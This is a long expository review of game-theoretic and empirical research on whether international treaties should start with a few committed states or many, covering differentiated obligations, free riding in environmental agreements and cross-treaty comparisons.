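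Chelotti and colleagues found that joining the Union moved states towards European positions more than applying did. Across 162 countries, membership moved a state's score on the Russian scale towards the Union by 0.22, compared with 0.13 for submitting an application. Among European countries alone, the effect of membership was 0.30, and the effect of applying was too small to distinguish from chance. Members did not drift back over the years, and on the Russian scale they kept moving towards the Union. These results are evidence against the idea that governments adopted European positions only to get in, because in that case they should have moved most while applying and drifted back after joining.

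The states that joined the European Union in 2004 started far from its foreign policy positions. In 1995, the Central and East European applicants aligned themselves with the Union's foreign policy declarations only about a quarter of the times they were invited to.

This undermines the assumption that membership leaves preferences unchanged, but it does not show how far the assumption is wrong for treaties. A government risks very little by giving a speech about world affairs, whereas an emissions limit or a tariff cut costs it money and may lose it votes. The researchers also chose the European Union partly because it is the most institutionalized organization of its kind, where any such effect should be easiest to find. A treaty whose members meet once a year would presumably change their preferences less.

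Suppose that, in the first worked example, the candidates move towards 14 twice as fast once admitted, with λ rising from 0.2 to 0.4, and that the founders do not discount the future. The middle founder then does best to admit the four after 7.1 years, when they have reached about 20, accepting some loss at first in return for a later gain. If membership made them move ten times as fast, the best date would be after 2.4 years. The founder would prefer to admit them at the very beginning only if membership made them move about 24 times as fast.

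The case for inclusive formation is stronger if the candidates would never change outside the agreement, because the founders then gain nothing by waiting and have to admit them at once or not at all. If the candidates start at 40 and move towards 14 at the original speed once they are members, the middle founder breaks even after 69 years. A founder that discounted the future at even 3 percent a year would never admit them. But these four candidates are extremely reluctant, and if they had started at 20, a founder that did not discount would break even in less than five years. An inclusive start could therefore make sense for states that are only mildly reluctant and need to be members before they will change.

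## What happens when members may take on different obligations

Every calculation so far assumes that all members must meet the same treaty level. Gilligan argues that the trade-off between breadth and depth exists only under this assumption.

Suppose three states share a polluted sea. States 1 and 2 badly want it clean, and State 3 doesn't much care. If all three must meet the same standard, either States 1 and 2 accept a looser one than they want or State 3 stays out. But State 3 only wants to keep its own factories running, and it gains nothing when its neighbours pollute more. A treaty could instead set low pollution limits for States 1 and 2 and a higher one for State 3, still below what it releases now, and all three would be better off.

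Obligations are uniform if they set the same policy level for every member and differentiated if they set different levels. According to NYU CIC's *What Makes International Agreements Work*, differentiated agreements are common, with some states accepting deep obligations and others shallow ones.

Uniform obligations can also be looser than the most willing states want. In the earlier five-state example, the founders' treaty level of 20 would have let State A pollute twice as much as it wanted to.

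### How the bargaining works

In Gilligan's model, each state controls only its own pollution. State i has an ideal level zᵢ for its own pollution, and it would like everyone else's to be zero. If it releases xᵢ, its utility is:

Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − (the sum of xⱼ² over all the other states)

The first term is what the state loses by cutting its own pollution, and the second is the harm it suffers from everyone else's. Utility is never above zero, so a state is better off the closer its utility is to zero. Without a treaty every state releases zᵢ, because it would lose by cutting alone and get nothing in return.

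A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that lists the states to invite and a limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, all the states go on polluting as before and another random draw picks the next proposer.

Members of a treaty can still cheat. If one does, the others return to their old pollution levels for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperating. This punishment also hurts the members imposing it, because they all share the same water.

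The proposer wants the other states to cut as much as possible, but its offer must satisfy two constraints. Under the participation constraint, an invited state must get at least as much from the treaty as it would expect from refusing and waiting for the next round. Under the compliance constraint, the state must get at least as much from keeping the treaty as from cheating and taking the punishment. The proposer offers each state just enough to meet the stricter constraint, and sets a limit of zero for any state that would still sign and comply.

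Reluctant states end up with looser limits. A state with a high zᵢ suffers less than its neighbours without a treaty because much of the pollution is its own. It can therefore hold out for better terms. Returning to pre-treaty pollution levels is also a milder punishment for it.

### Adding a reluctant fifth state

Gilligan's Proposition 2 (unrelated to Proposition 2 in the 1998 paper) states that adding a member never makes the policies of existing members other than the proposer less cooperative.

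To see why, suppose the proposer has worked out its best treaty for four states and then considers inviting a fifth, which would cut its own pollution a little. The other members would then gain more from the treaty than they need in order to sign. The proposer could use up this slack by polluting more itself. It could also ask State 2 for a further cut, which would benefit States 3 and 4 and so create more slack, allowing the proposer to ask them for further cuts too. The proposer therefore takes much of its gain as stricter limits for the others. These extra cuts benefit it less as the limits approach zero, so it eventually takes part of the gain as a looser limit for itself.

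In the numerical example, States 1 to 4 each have an ideal level of 1, State 5 has an ideal level of 2, and State 1 is the proposer. Gilligan compares a treaty among all five states with one in which the first four have somehow committed themselves to excluding State 5.

| | No treaty | States 1 to 4 only | All five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1's pollution | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Pollution of States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
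| State 5's pollution | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |
| State 5's utility | −4 | −0.549 | −0.739 |

If the four leave State 5 out, total pollution is 3.465 instead of 2.182. Only about half of the increase comes from State 5. The rest comes from members, as States 2 to 4 each release 0.333 instead of 0.11.

State 1 is an exception. Its limit is looser when State 5 joins, which counts as a trade-off by Gilligan's definition. Gilligan concedes in a footnote that the proposer's policy will typically loosen, though never by enough to cancel the other members' cuts. So the trade-off disappears for the group as a whole, but not for every member.

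The published figures also contain an arithmetic slip. When the participation constraints are the ones that bind, as they are here, the model's formulas for the limits are:

State 1: c₁ = z₁ / (1 + Λ)

Any other member: cⱼ = λⱼzⱼ / (1 + Λ)

λⱼ measures how tightly State j's constraint binds, and Λ is the sum of these values. With all five states in the treaty, λ is 0.214 for each of States 2 to 4 and 1.302 for State 5, so Λ is 1.944. State 1's limit should then be 1/2.944, or 0.340. The published figure of 0.514 is 1/1.944, which leaves out the one.

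With the formulas applied correctly, States 2 to 4 each release 0.073 if State 5 joins, and total pollution is 1.44. If State 5 doesn't join, they each release 0.228, and total pollution is 3.00. The correction doesn't reverse any of the comparisons, but it changes State 5's utility a lot, to −1.38 inside the treaty and −0.26 outside.

### Why the fifth state joins at all

State 5 is better off outside the treaty even on the published figures, and the difference is about six times as large on the corrected figures. It accepts only because the treaty can't start until every invited state has agreed. If it refuses, the other four keep polluting at their old levels while the talks continue, and State 5's utility stays at −4.

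Most real treaties, however, come into force once a certain number of states have ratified them, so State 5 could stay out and still enjoy the cleaner water. Gilligan admits this limitation. The model shows that a reluctant member need not loosen the limits on everybody else, but it assumes away free riding, which might keep that member from joining.

But if members must share one limit, some states will refuse to join. Suppose State 5's ideal level were 3. Without a treaty, its utility would still be −4. Even the common limit it would like best, 0.6, would lower its utility to −7.2, so it would refuse any common limit. With separate limits, State 5 could cut from 3 to 2 while the others cut from 1 to 0.5, which would raise its utility to −2. The other four states would gain as well.

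In the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, founders keep reluctant states waiting because newcomers would vote to loosen the treaty for everyone. But if each member has its own limit, a newcomer wants to loosen only its own. It might still threaten to vote against the others' interests to get better terms, but it has no reason to want its neighbours to pollute more. The founders therefore gain much less by making it wait, and in the meantime it keeps polluting at its old level.

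### Which treaties fit

Gilligan cites the GATT as a treaty that fits the model. Its members did not have to set identical tariffs, so a protectionist state like India could join without forcing the others to raise theirs. The International Monetary Fund began with an equally broad membership in 1946, when its thirty-nine members made up about 89 percent of the world's market economies. Its designers don't seem to have worried about whether all of them really supported stable exchange rates. Under the Montreal Protocol, the United States, Japan and Canada had different levels of ozone-depleting emissions.

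Some policies of the European Union are closer to the 1998 model. Members of the European Community had to charge a common tariff on goods from outside, and some had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken to do so. The United States objected that this broke their GATT commitments and retaliated, in a dispute known as the Chicken War. The single currency is an even clearer case, because its members share one money supply. Governments discussed whether some states should adopt it before others, and they set conditions on deficits and inflation that states had to meet before joining. Gilligan suggests that these conditions may have been meant to keep out governments that would have wanted too much inflation.

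The contrast is suggestive, but the evidence from the GATT is thin. Gilligan relies partly on the fact that its founders did not debate breadth against depth. But they could have faced a trade-off without discussing it, or accepted some loss of depth because they wanted allies. Bearce and colleagues cite the same lack of debate as a reason a trade-off would be hard to find in the GATT, though they looked for one anyway. Trade also differs from pollution because members can withhold the benefits from outsiders. Gilligan expects his result to hold for treaties with this feature but did not model them.

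The Montreal Protocol is also ambiguous because the same rule can set different limits for different states. If a treaty requires every state to halve its emissions, each state's limit depends on how much it emitted before. Different limits therefore don't prove that negotiators adjusted the obligations to suit reluctant states.

### Equal effort from unequal states

*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) again finds a trade-off between breadth and depth. In its model, states contribute to something that benefits all of them, and the largest state chooses how much effort to demand and from which states. Every contributor must make the same effort, much as a treaty might require the same percentage cut from everyone. This effort is equally burdensome for each state, but a large state's effort produces more. If a contributor fails to deliver, the largest state halts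 the project temporarily.

The smallest states are the hardest to keep in the agreement. A small state's contribution barely changes the total, so if it cheats, it avoids all the effort and loses very little until the punishment starts. The more the leading state demands, the larger a state must be for contributing to be worthwhile. Deeper cooperation therefore tends to mean fewer contributors, even though all the states in this model value the result equally and differ only in size.

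The strength of the trade-off depends on the mix of states. Stone and colleagues work through three sets of five potential contributors. The total size and the size of the leading state are the same in each set.

| Sizes of the five states | Effort demanded from all five | Effort demanded without the smallest | Effort demanded from the two largest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.07, 0.25, 0.85, 0.85 | 13.89 | 13.99 | 14.47 |
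| 0.02, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75, 0.85 | 13.89 | 14.98 | 12.34 |
| 0.12, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 | 14.88 | 13.07 | 10.45 |

In the first set there is a trade-off, because the leading state can demand more each time membership shrinks, but the gain is so small that it still does best with all five. In the second set it does best by dropping only the smallest state. In the third there is no trade-off, because each extra contributor makes the project more valuable and so supports a higher level of effort.

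Stone and colleagues then simulated thousands of randomly drawn sets of states. On average, a larger leading state built a smaller coalition and demanded more effort from it. When most states were small, the coalition accounted for 32 to 44 percent of the potential contributors' combined size, compared with 54 to 62 percent when there were fewer states of more even size.

In a footnote, Stone and colleagues concede that if the leading state could set a separate quota for each country, it would do better and every state would take part. So they agree with Gilligan's logic, but they argue that in practice states almost always set contributions by a general rule, such as dues based on the size of each country's economy or equal percentage cuts in tariffs, emissions or fishing fleets. They would count a ban on making chlorofluorocarbons as a uniform policy, although Gilligan uses the treaty on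 those chemicals as an example of differentiated policies.

The Kyoto Protocol seems to be an exception because it gave industrialized countries different emission targets. Stone and colleagues reply that negotiators still argued about general rules, such as which base year post-communist countries could use and how much credit a country should get for its forests. This reply is only partly convincing, because a general rule can be written to suit particular countries. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier describe the extra allowances for absorbing carbon as a major concession by the European Union that persuaded Japan, Canada and Russia to ratify.

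### The price of tailoring

Differentiated obligations are useful, but states don't use them everywhere. Thompson and Verdier explain this as a trade-off. A uniform treaty has to offer every member the incentive that the most reluctant one needs, so the others get more than they needed to join. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Separate deals avoid it, but someone has to negotiate and monitor each of them. A hundred states would need 4,950 deals if every pair made its own.

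Suppose a founder wants five states to join, and they need incentives worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Each agreement costs 10 to negotiate and maintain, however many states it includes.

| Approach | Incentives | Cost of agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty with the same terms for all five | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Five separate deals | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| One treaty for the first four, a separate deal for the fifth | 26 | 20 | 46 |

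The mixed approach costs the least. A treaty with only the first four states would cost 26. Adding the fifth costs another 20 if it gets its own deal and 34 if every member must have the same terms. If the fifth state's membership is worth 25 to the founder, the founder will include it only when obligations can differ. This is Gilligan's point, except that tailoring obligations now has a cost, and including a state may still cost too much.

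The founder also has to know what each state needs. If it doesn't, all five can claim to need 10, and the separate deals no longer save anything. Thompson and Verdier conclude that the founder should then offer every state the same terms and let each decide whether to join. In the example, the founder could offer 4 and lose the fifth state, or offer 10 and pay the full 60. Gilligan's model avoids this problem by assuming that every state knows how reluctant the others are. In real talks, a government has an incentive to exaggerate its reluctance if that can get it a looser limit.

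Thompson and Verdier illustrate the argument with four policy areas. Agreements to protect foreign investment are easy to negotiate and monitor, partly because they follow a standard model and a mistreated company notices at once, and governments have signed more than 2,700 bilateral ones. Human rights agreements are hard to negotiate and monitor, but governments are unwilling to give up much to change how other states treat their own citizens. Human rights treaties are mostly broad, shallow and uniform. In climate and trade, both tailoring and uniformity have large drawbacks, so states combine them, and Thompson and Verdier expect the most exclusion there. Only thirty-eight countries took on binding targets in the climate agreements they examined. The prediction fits trade less well, since more than three-quarters of all states had joined by the mid-1990s. Thompson and Verdier also judged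 for themselves which drawbacks were large in each area, so the four cases make the theory plausible but don't really test it.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 took differentiation further by letting each government decide what to contribute. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) argue in *Paris* that governments had to accept vague obligations to reach that agreement. Harstad (2023), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, models the move from Kyoto to Paris and finds that the method of bargaining affects how many states take part, what quotas they accept and how much they invest in technology. The Paris Agreement differs from Gilligan's treaty, in which State 5 gets a looser limit but the other states bargain over that limit and punish State 5 if it exceeds it.

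### When a looser limit is safe

To find out whether an agreement faces the trade-off between breadth and depth, negotiators can ask what would go wrong if one member had a looser limit than the rest. A common currency or tariff would no longer be common, so these agreements need a uniform obligation, and the reasons for starting with the willing states apply in full. If the aim is to reduce a total, such as the pollution in a shared sea, a state with a looser limit would cut its pollution by less, which is still better than not cutting it at all.

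The willing states must also be prepared to keep their own limits when a neighbour has a looser one. In Gilligan's model they always are, because a cut costs a state the same whatever the others do. They are less likely to be prepared to do this if factories can move to the country with the loosest rules, because a strict limit then costs a willing state more. Its government may insist that every state accept the same limit.

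Finally, negotiators need an affordable way to check how much a limit would actually burden each government. Without one, they will tend to choose uniform terms even where the problem would allow different ones, and the most reluctant states will either stay out or weaken the terms for everyone.

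## What happens when outsiders benefit without joining

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, reluctant states want to join and the founders decide when to let them in. With many environmental problems, by contrast, the founders want every country to join, but a country that stays out benefits from the atmosphere the members protect without helping to protect it.

Economists who study environmental treaties therefore tend to start from free riding rather than differences in what states want. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett predicted that treaties would be either "narrow but deep", with a few signatories promising a lot, or "broad but shallow", with many promising very little. Climate negotiators have since confirmed the prediction "with depressing regularity", according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. Neither kind of treaty achieves much,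 so economists have asked which does better.

Most models of treaties that also benefit outsiders let some countries join while others stay out. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) instead considers a treaty that every country joins, with obligations set at the best level that still keeps everyone in. Countries often do better with this broad treaty than with a deep one among a few, provided the usual condition for rational behaviour is weakened somewhat.

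*Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) also finds that modest targets can attract more members and achieve more overall, without requiring everyone to join. *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004), an earlier working paper, sets out the reasoning in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### Why the fourth country stays out

Suppose twenty identical countries can each cut (or "abate") their pollution. Every unit that any country abates is worth 1 to each of the twenty. Abating q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone abates 1 unit, because beyond that point further abatement costs it more than it gains.

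Members of an agreement also take each other's benefits into account. In a group of k members, a unit of abatement is worth k to the group, so each member abates k units under a fully ambitious agreement. Under a more modest agreement, members count only a fraction α of the group's benefit, so each abates αk units.

A member that leaves goes back to abating 1 unit, and each remaining member then abates α less, because the group is smaller. By staying, the member raises total abatement by α(2k − 1) − 1, but it pays α²k²/2 − 1/2 more than it would outside. It therefore stays as long as:

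α(2k − 1) − 1/2 − α²k²/2 ≥ 0

At full ambition (α = 1), three members each abate 3 units. If one left, it would save 4 in costs and lose 4 units of abatement, 2 of its own and 1 from each of the others, so it is just willing to stay. With four members, each would abate 4 units. Leaving would then save a member 7.5 and lose it only 6, so it would leave.

So the fourth country stays out, and it would do so even if there were two hundred countries instead of twenty, however long the founders waited. In the 1998 model, waiting helps because outsiders become more willing to cooperate. Here, outsiders want clean air as much as members do, but they prefer that others pay for it.

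The calculation assumes that a country thinking of leaving expects the others to stay. If it feared that others would follow, it might stay. *Dynamic Effects on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (de Zeeuw, 2008) studies countries that look ahead in this way while emissions adjust over time. Large agreements can then be stable as well as small ones, but only if emissions do little harm relative to the cost of abatement.

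### Asking for less

With a lower α, each member's obligation is lighter at any group size, so more countries are willing to stay. The largest stable group size is (2 + √(3 − 2α))/α, rounded down to a whole number. The table shows the results for three levels of ambition, with gains measured against having no agreement.

| Ambition (α) | Largest stable size | Abatement by each member | Extra abatement in total | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
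|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 3.5 | 35 | 29.4 | 35 |

The broader agreement, with a quarter of full ambition, produces almost six times as much extra abatement as the fully ambitious one and leaves both members and outsiders much better off. This result contradicts the advice to start with a deep agreement among a few states.

But "shallow" is a misleading name for the broad agreement, because each member's obligation grows with the number of members. Each of the six members at half ambition abates 3 units, the same as each of the three at full ambition, and each of the fourteen at a quarter of full ambition abates slightly more. The broad agreement is shallower only when compared with a full-ambition agreement of the same size.

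For the same reason, a modest agreement is a poor choice for a small group. At α = 0.25, four members would each abate 1 unit, the same as with no agreement. The agreement increases abatement only once a fifth country joins. In this model, governments that want to start with a small group therefore need a deep agreement from the outset.

Even the broad agreement achieves far less than full cooperation would. If all twenty countries cooperated fully, each would abate 20 units, which is 380 more in total than without an agreement. The most ambitious agreement that all twenty would stay in has an α of about 0.18 and adds only about 52 units. Finus and Maus likewise conclude that countries can't reach the best possible outcome with modest targets.

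### Widening a deep agreement

Founders who began with deep commitments can still lower their ambition to attract others. Finus finds that when outsiders join on easier terms, total pollution falls and every country gains, including those that remain outside. The newcomers must gain, since they would otherwise have refused to join.

A small concession isn't enough, however. Suppose the three founders offer to lower their ambition to an α of about 0.8, just enough for a group of four to be stable. The fourth country would gain about 4.2 as a member, but it already gains 6 from the founders' efforts without doing anything extra, so it will refuse if it can leave the old terms in place. At an α of 0.65, five countries could form a stable group and each would gain about 6.5, so the founders have to bring in at least two countries together.

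This counts against admitting states one at a time. In the 1998 model, the founders delay admitting large groups of newcomers because they would have the votes to loosen the treaty. In this model, the founders loosen the treaty themselves, and a large group of newcomers is an advantage because each one can see the others taking on part of the work.

The founders also give up much less than in the voting model. If they halve their ambition and grow from three members to six, each founder still abates 3 units but gains 8 instead of 2.

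### Who decides to join

The model assumes that members do what the agreement requires. Spycher and Winkler (2022), in *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, object that no member has an interest in following such a rule. They propose an arrangement that would give members an incentive to limit pollution. Each member issues as many pollution permits as it likes, but an international agency auctions a fixed share of them and divides the money equally. Because a government has to share much of the revenue from any extra permits, it issues fewer. By their formula, six members that wanted half of full ambition would have to let the agency auction 80 percent of the permits.

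When voters choose the government that will carry out a modest agreement, those in a member country have a reason to elect one that cares more about pollution than they do. The agreement sets each member's pollution cuts according to how much all the members' governments care, so electing a greener government also makes the other members cut more.

Suppose voters first decide whether their country joins, perhaps by referendum, and then elect a government. If the agreement aims for half of full ambition, voters in the six member countries would elect governments that care twice as much about pollution as they do. Each member would then have to abate 6 units instead of 3, which brings the agreement back to full ambition. At that level a member is better off leaving, so the agreement shrinks back to three members. If each additional unit of pollution does more harm than the last, the agreement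 keeps at most two members.

The result is very different if voters first elect a government and then let it decide whether to join. With twenty countries and an α of 0.18, governments that care roughly 5.5 times as much as their voters would all join. The agreement is modest by the governments' standards, but it gives voters exactly the abatement they would have chosen under full cooperation.

This second result seems too optimistic to rely on. In the main version of the model, with ten countries, voters might need governments that worry about climate change nine times as much as they do, which Spycher and Winkler compare to "a climate change denier delegating to a radical environmental activist". A less extreme choice would still help a lot, since they also calculate that governments three times as concerned as their voters could achieve 83 percent of the ideal abatement. But their calculation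 holds the number of members fixed while voters choose, and a country might do better still by electing a government that doesn't care about climate change and will keep it out of the agreement.

Real countries mix the two orders, because one government may sign a treaty that several later governments carry out. The case for modest terms is therefore less secure than the simple model suggests, but the delegation model does not support starting with deep terms as a way to grow.

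### Agreements that grow towards a deadline

So far each agreement has had a single stable size. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2022), a working paper from the Quebec research centre CIRANO, models countries that can join or leave at any moment. The countries build up a stock of something that benefits everyone, such as climate protection. Members give each other's benefits a weight between zero and one, which is close to one in a tight agreement and lower in a loose one.

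The numerical example has 120 countries and ten periods. A member contributes one unit at a time. Each unit costs the member 12 and then benefits every country by 1 per period until the end. Countries discount future benefits at 10 percent per period, so even a unit contributed at the start is worth only about 6.3 to each country, less than its cost, and no country would contribute alone.

Under a tight agreement with a weight of 0.8, a group of three values a unit of contribution at 6.3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8), or about 16, which is more than it costs. A group of two would value it at about 11, which is less than it costs, and would contribute nothing. Each of the three therefore stays, knowing that the others would stop contributing if it left. A fourth country can stay out because the three will contribute without it. With a weight of 0.2, the smallest group that will contribute has six members.

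As the end approaches, each new unit has less time to be useful. It takes a larger group to make contributing worthwhile, so membership grows. The formula in the paper gives these numbers:

| Periods elapsed | Members, tight agreement (weight 0.8) | Members, loose agreement (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 9 | 30 |
| 9 | 16 | 60 |
| 9.5 | 31 | 120 |

Each agreement ends when even all 120 countries together would no longer find a contribution worthwhile. The loose agreement reaches that point after 9.50 periods and the tight one after 9.87, a difference of only about 4 percent. Colombo and colleagues present this as a new trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. In their example, each member of the loose agreement contributes as much as each member of the tight one, and because more countries contribute, the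 loose agreement brings higher global welfare for as long as it lasts.

A small agreement can therefore grow without anyone persuading or admitting new members. But the growth comes entirely from the deadline, and it happens under tight agreements as well as loose ones. If the countries expected to go on benefiting forever, membership would stay constant, at two under both agreements in the example. Colombo and colleagues also mention an earlier model by Rubio and Ulph in which membership shrinks as pollution builds up. Whether membership grows or shrinks therefore depends heavily on what the model assumes about the future.

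They compare their predictions with ratifications of six real agreements. The Kyoto Protocol went from 5 ratifications to 101 in five years, while the World Heritage Convention of 1972 went from 1 to 34. They explain the difference by classing the World Heritage Convention as tighter, but this is hard to accept as a test because they assigned the degrees of tightness themselves after seeing which agreements had grown faster. Counting ratifications also treats all members of the Kyoto Protocol alike, although most had no binding target. Membership could also grow simply because parliaments take years to approve treaties.

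### When members can keep the benefits

The case for modest terms depends on outsiders benefiting as much as members do. Suppose members in the twenty-country example could keep the benefits of their abatement to themselves. At full ambition, each member's net benefit would be 4.5 in a group of three and 200 in a group of all twenty, compared with 0.5 for a country on its own. Every outsider would want to join, and the founders could make outsiders wait or meet conditions. The 1998 model describes this situation.

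Governments can attach other benefits to membership, such as access to a trade or research agreement. Finus cites several studies in which this raises participation, but doubts that it is easy in practice. Package deals among many countries are difficult to negotiate, and it is hard to exclude a country from a trade agreement or defence pact for not signing an environmental treaty.

Another remedy is a rule that the treaty takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. Suppose a fully ambitious agreement needs ten members to begin. Each of the ten would gain 40.5 if it went ahead and nothing if it failed, so all ten would sign. But once it was in force, a country that left while the other nine carried on would gain 72 instead of 40.5. The rule keeps members in only if the agreement collapses when one of them leaves, which is similar to the unanimity that Gilligan assumes.

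Members can also punish outsiders, if they are willing to accept some loss themselves. In *A dynamic model for international environmental agreements* (2007), which includes such punishment, the agreement may end up with all countries, some of them or none. When more than one outcome is possible, the result depends on how polluted the environment already is and how many countries signed at the start, so a founding group can be too small to grow.

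The simple example also assumes that outsiders abate 1 unit whatever the members do. In reality, outsiders might respond to the members' efforts by abating less or, in the case of AI, by speeding up development. Finus argues that this strengthens the case for modest terms, because outsiders have less reason to cut back when the members do less.

Finally, these models mostly treat countries as identical, so no state starts out more willing to join than another. Finus sees no reason why modest terms should stop being beneficial when countries differ, and Spycher and Winkler extend their results to unlike countries in a simplified version of their model. Colombo and colleagues expect their results to hold if the differences are small. But real outsiders stay out for different reasons. A government that cares little about a problem may become more willing to join as evidence builds up, and the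 founders can wait for it. A government that cares but prefers to free ride has more reason to stay out the more the founders do, so the founders have to offer it easier terms or make staying out less attractive.

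## What comparisons of treaties show

The case for starting small depends on the voting rule, whether members can have different obligations, and whether outsiders benefit without joining. Few real treaties fit one set of assumptions neatly, so researchers have compared many treaties to see what happens in practice. Four studies directly address breadth and depth, but only one compares treaties that started small with treaties that started large.

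### Twenty environmental treaties

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compared twenty environmental agreements, separating those that governments had built sequentially from those that had started with nearly everyone. They scored the depth of each agreement from 1 to 5, with 5 the deepest. The paper also includes a test that uses trade within the European Union.

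| | Sequential construction | Inclusive formation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agreements | 7 | 13 |
| Average depth | 3.43 | 1.62 |
| Average number of members | 94 | 82 |

The sequential agreements scored about twice as high and had slightly more members, so small membership doesn't explain their depth. The theory calls for this comparison, between agreements that reached similar sizes by different routes.

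If the scores were whole numbers, the thirteen inclusive agreements scored 21 points in total, only 8 more than if each had scored the minimum of 1. At least five must therefore have scored 1, so the low average doesn't come from one or two unusually bad treaties.

The result is more sensitive to how one classifies the treaties. Suppose two of the seven sequential agreements scored 5 and another researcher classified them as inclusive. The averages would then be 2.80 for sequential agreements and 2.07 for inclusive ones, and more than half of the gap would disappear. Researchers could easily disagree about the Montreal Protocol, for example, because its short list of first members looks like a small start, but other states were free to join from the beginning.

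Scoring depth also takes judgement, because the coder has to estimate what states would have done without the treaty. A coder who knows that a few keen governments founded an agreement may expect it to be deep and so score it as deep.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concede a more basic problem, selection. Governments chose how to build each of these agreements, and their reasons may also have affected its depth. A few governments that badly want strict rules may go ahead by themselves, while if nobody wants strict rules, governments lose little by inviting everyone. The demand for strict rules would then produce both the small start and the deep treaty, and starting small might contribute nothing.

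Gray and Slapin (2013) argue in *Exit Options and the Effectiveness of Regional Economic Organizations* that the conditions that produce effective and broad agreements come from outside the agreement, not from its design. They studied economic organizations, but the same could be true of environmental treaties. For instance, the new substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons would have made a strict ozone treaty easier to reach whether it started with a few countries or many.

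The gap of 1.81 points is almost half the scale. In the earlier example with fifteen states and a two-thirds rule, starting small moved the treaty by only a seventh of the distance between the most willing state and the most reluctant. Under unanimity, the founders could have kept their original level, and the difference would have been about a third of that distance. The comparison is loose because a depth score isn't a position on a line of ideal points. But if the voting model explains most of the gap, these treaties must have been very hard to loosen.

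Downs's comparison of twenty-one environmental agreements, published the same year, also supported building agreements gradually. It probably includes many of the same treaties, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Whether strict terms keep states away

Bernauer and colleagues studied 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They took the text of each one as given and counted how many states had ratified it by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They also recorded whether each one had certain features, such as numerical targets or an enforcement procedure.

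They then estimated how each feature affects the number of ratifications. The model works like this:

expected ratifications = years open × e^(sum of the coefficients for the treaty's features)

Each feature therefore multiplies the total number of ratifications. The coefficient for numerical targets is −0.356, and e^(−0.356) is 0.70, so a treaty with targets gets 30 percent fewer ratifications than an otherwise similar treaty without them. The last column of the table gives 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

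| Feature | Effect on ratifications | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Aid for any member | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |

Bernauer and colleagues find only limited evidence of a dilemma between breadth and depth. Targets deter some states from joining, but monitoring and enforcement have no significant effect on participation, and aid more than offsets the effect of targets. They infer that negotiators need not weaken a global treaty to get more states to join.

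The estimate for enforcement is too imprecise to rule out a loss of a fifth of the ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues also concede that most enforcement clauses in these treaties may be nominal. If governments know that nobody will punish them, an enforcement clause gives them no reason to stay out of a treaty. The study therefore can't show how governments would react to the kind of enforcement that Downs and colleagues thought a deep treaty needs.

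The figure for aid is hard to take literally. An increase of 648 percent means about seven and a half times as many ratifications, and there are not enough countries for a treaty with thirty ratifications to grow that much. For the Kyoto Protocol, for example, the model predicts 64 ratifications, while 109 states had ratified it. Without the protocol's aid for developing countries, the prediction would fall to about nine.

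More likely, negotiators offer aid in the treaties that most need the whole world to join, and those treaties would have attracted many members anyway. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found that aid had a larger effect among the poorest countries, which suggests that some of the effect is real.

The yes-or-no coding also hides large differences in depth. Kyoto and the Montreal Protocol have identical entries for every feature in the model. The model predicts about eight ratifications a year for each, and its total for Montreal, 145, is higher only because that treaty had been open for about ten years longer. Ratifications by states that had no Kyoto target still count as evidence that states will join a treaty with targets.

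Bernauer and colleagues tried finer scales, but too few treaties fitted the extra categories and the coding became less reliable. Their main findings held when they dropped the protocols, which left 143 treaties, and when they looked separately at rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies.

A harder problem is that negotiators write treaties with ratification in mind. If they expect a strict target to drive states away, they may soften it, and the states will then ratify. For this reason, Bernauer and colleagues think they probably underestimate how much targets deter states. They argue that the number of ratifications would vary less if negotiators always adjusted treaties to suit everyone. The variation shows that the adjustment is incomplete, but even a partial adjustment would bias the results. The toughest problems may also never lead to a finished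 treaty.

The study can't test the order in which states join because it has only one membership total for each treaty. A treaty that ten keen states founded and 140 others joined later looks the same as one that 150 states joined at once. The sample also leaves out amendments, although governments often deepen a treaty by amending it.

More recent work complicates the finding about targets. In *Agree to disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2025) built an index of how precise five climate agreements were between 1995 and 2018. They found that vagueness generally made countries less willing to ratify, and that countries that did ratify vague agreements tended to have higher carbon dioxide emissions.

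In their theory, the effect of precision depends on what governments are able to carry out. Precise obligations deter states from joining when many of them have weak institutions or when the differences between them are large, but attract members when most have at least moderately capable institutions. That could reconcile the two studies, since the sample of 211 global treaties includes many that matter mainly to poorer countries. But the five agreements differ in many ways besides precision, so it is difficult to separate the effect of vague wording from the effects of other features of the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement.

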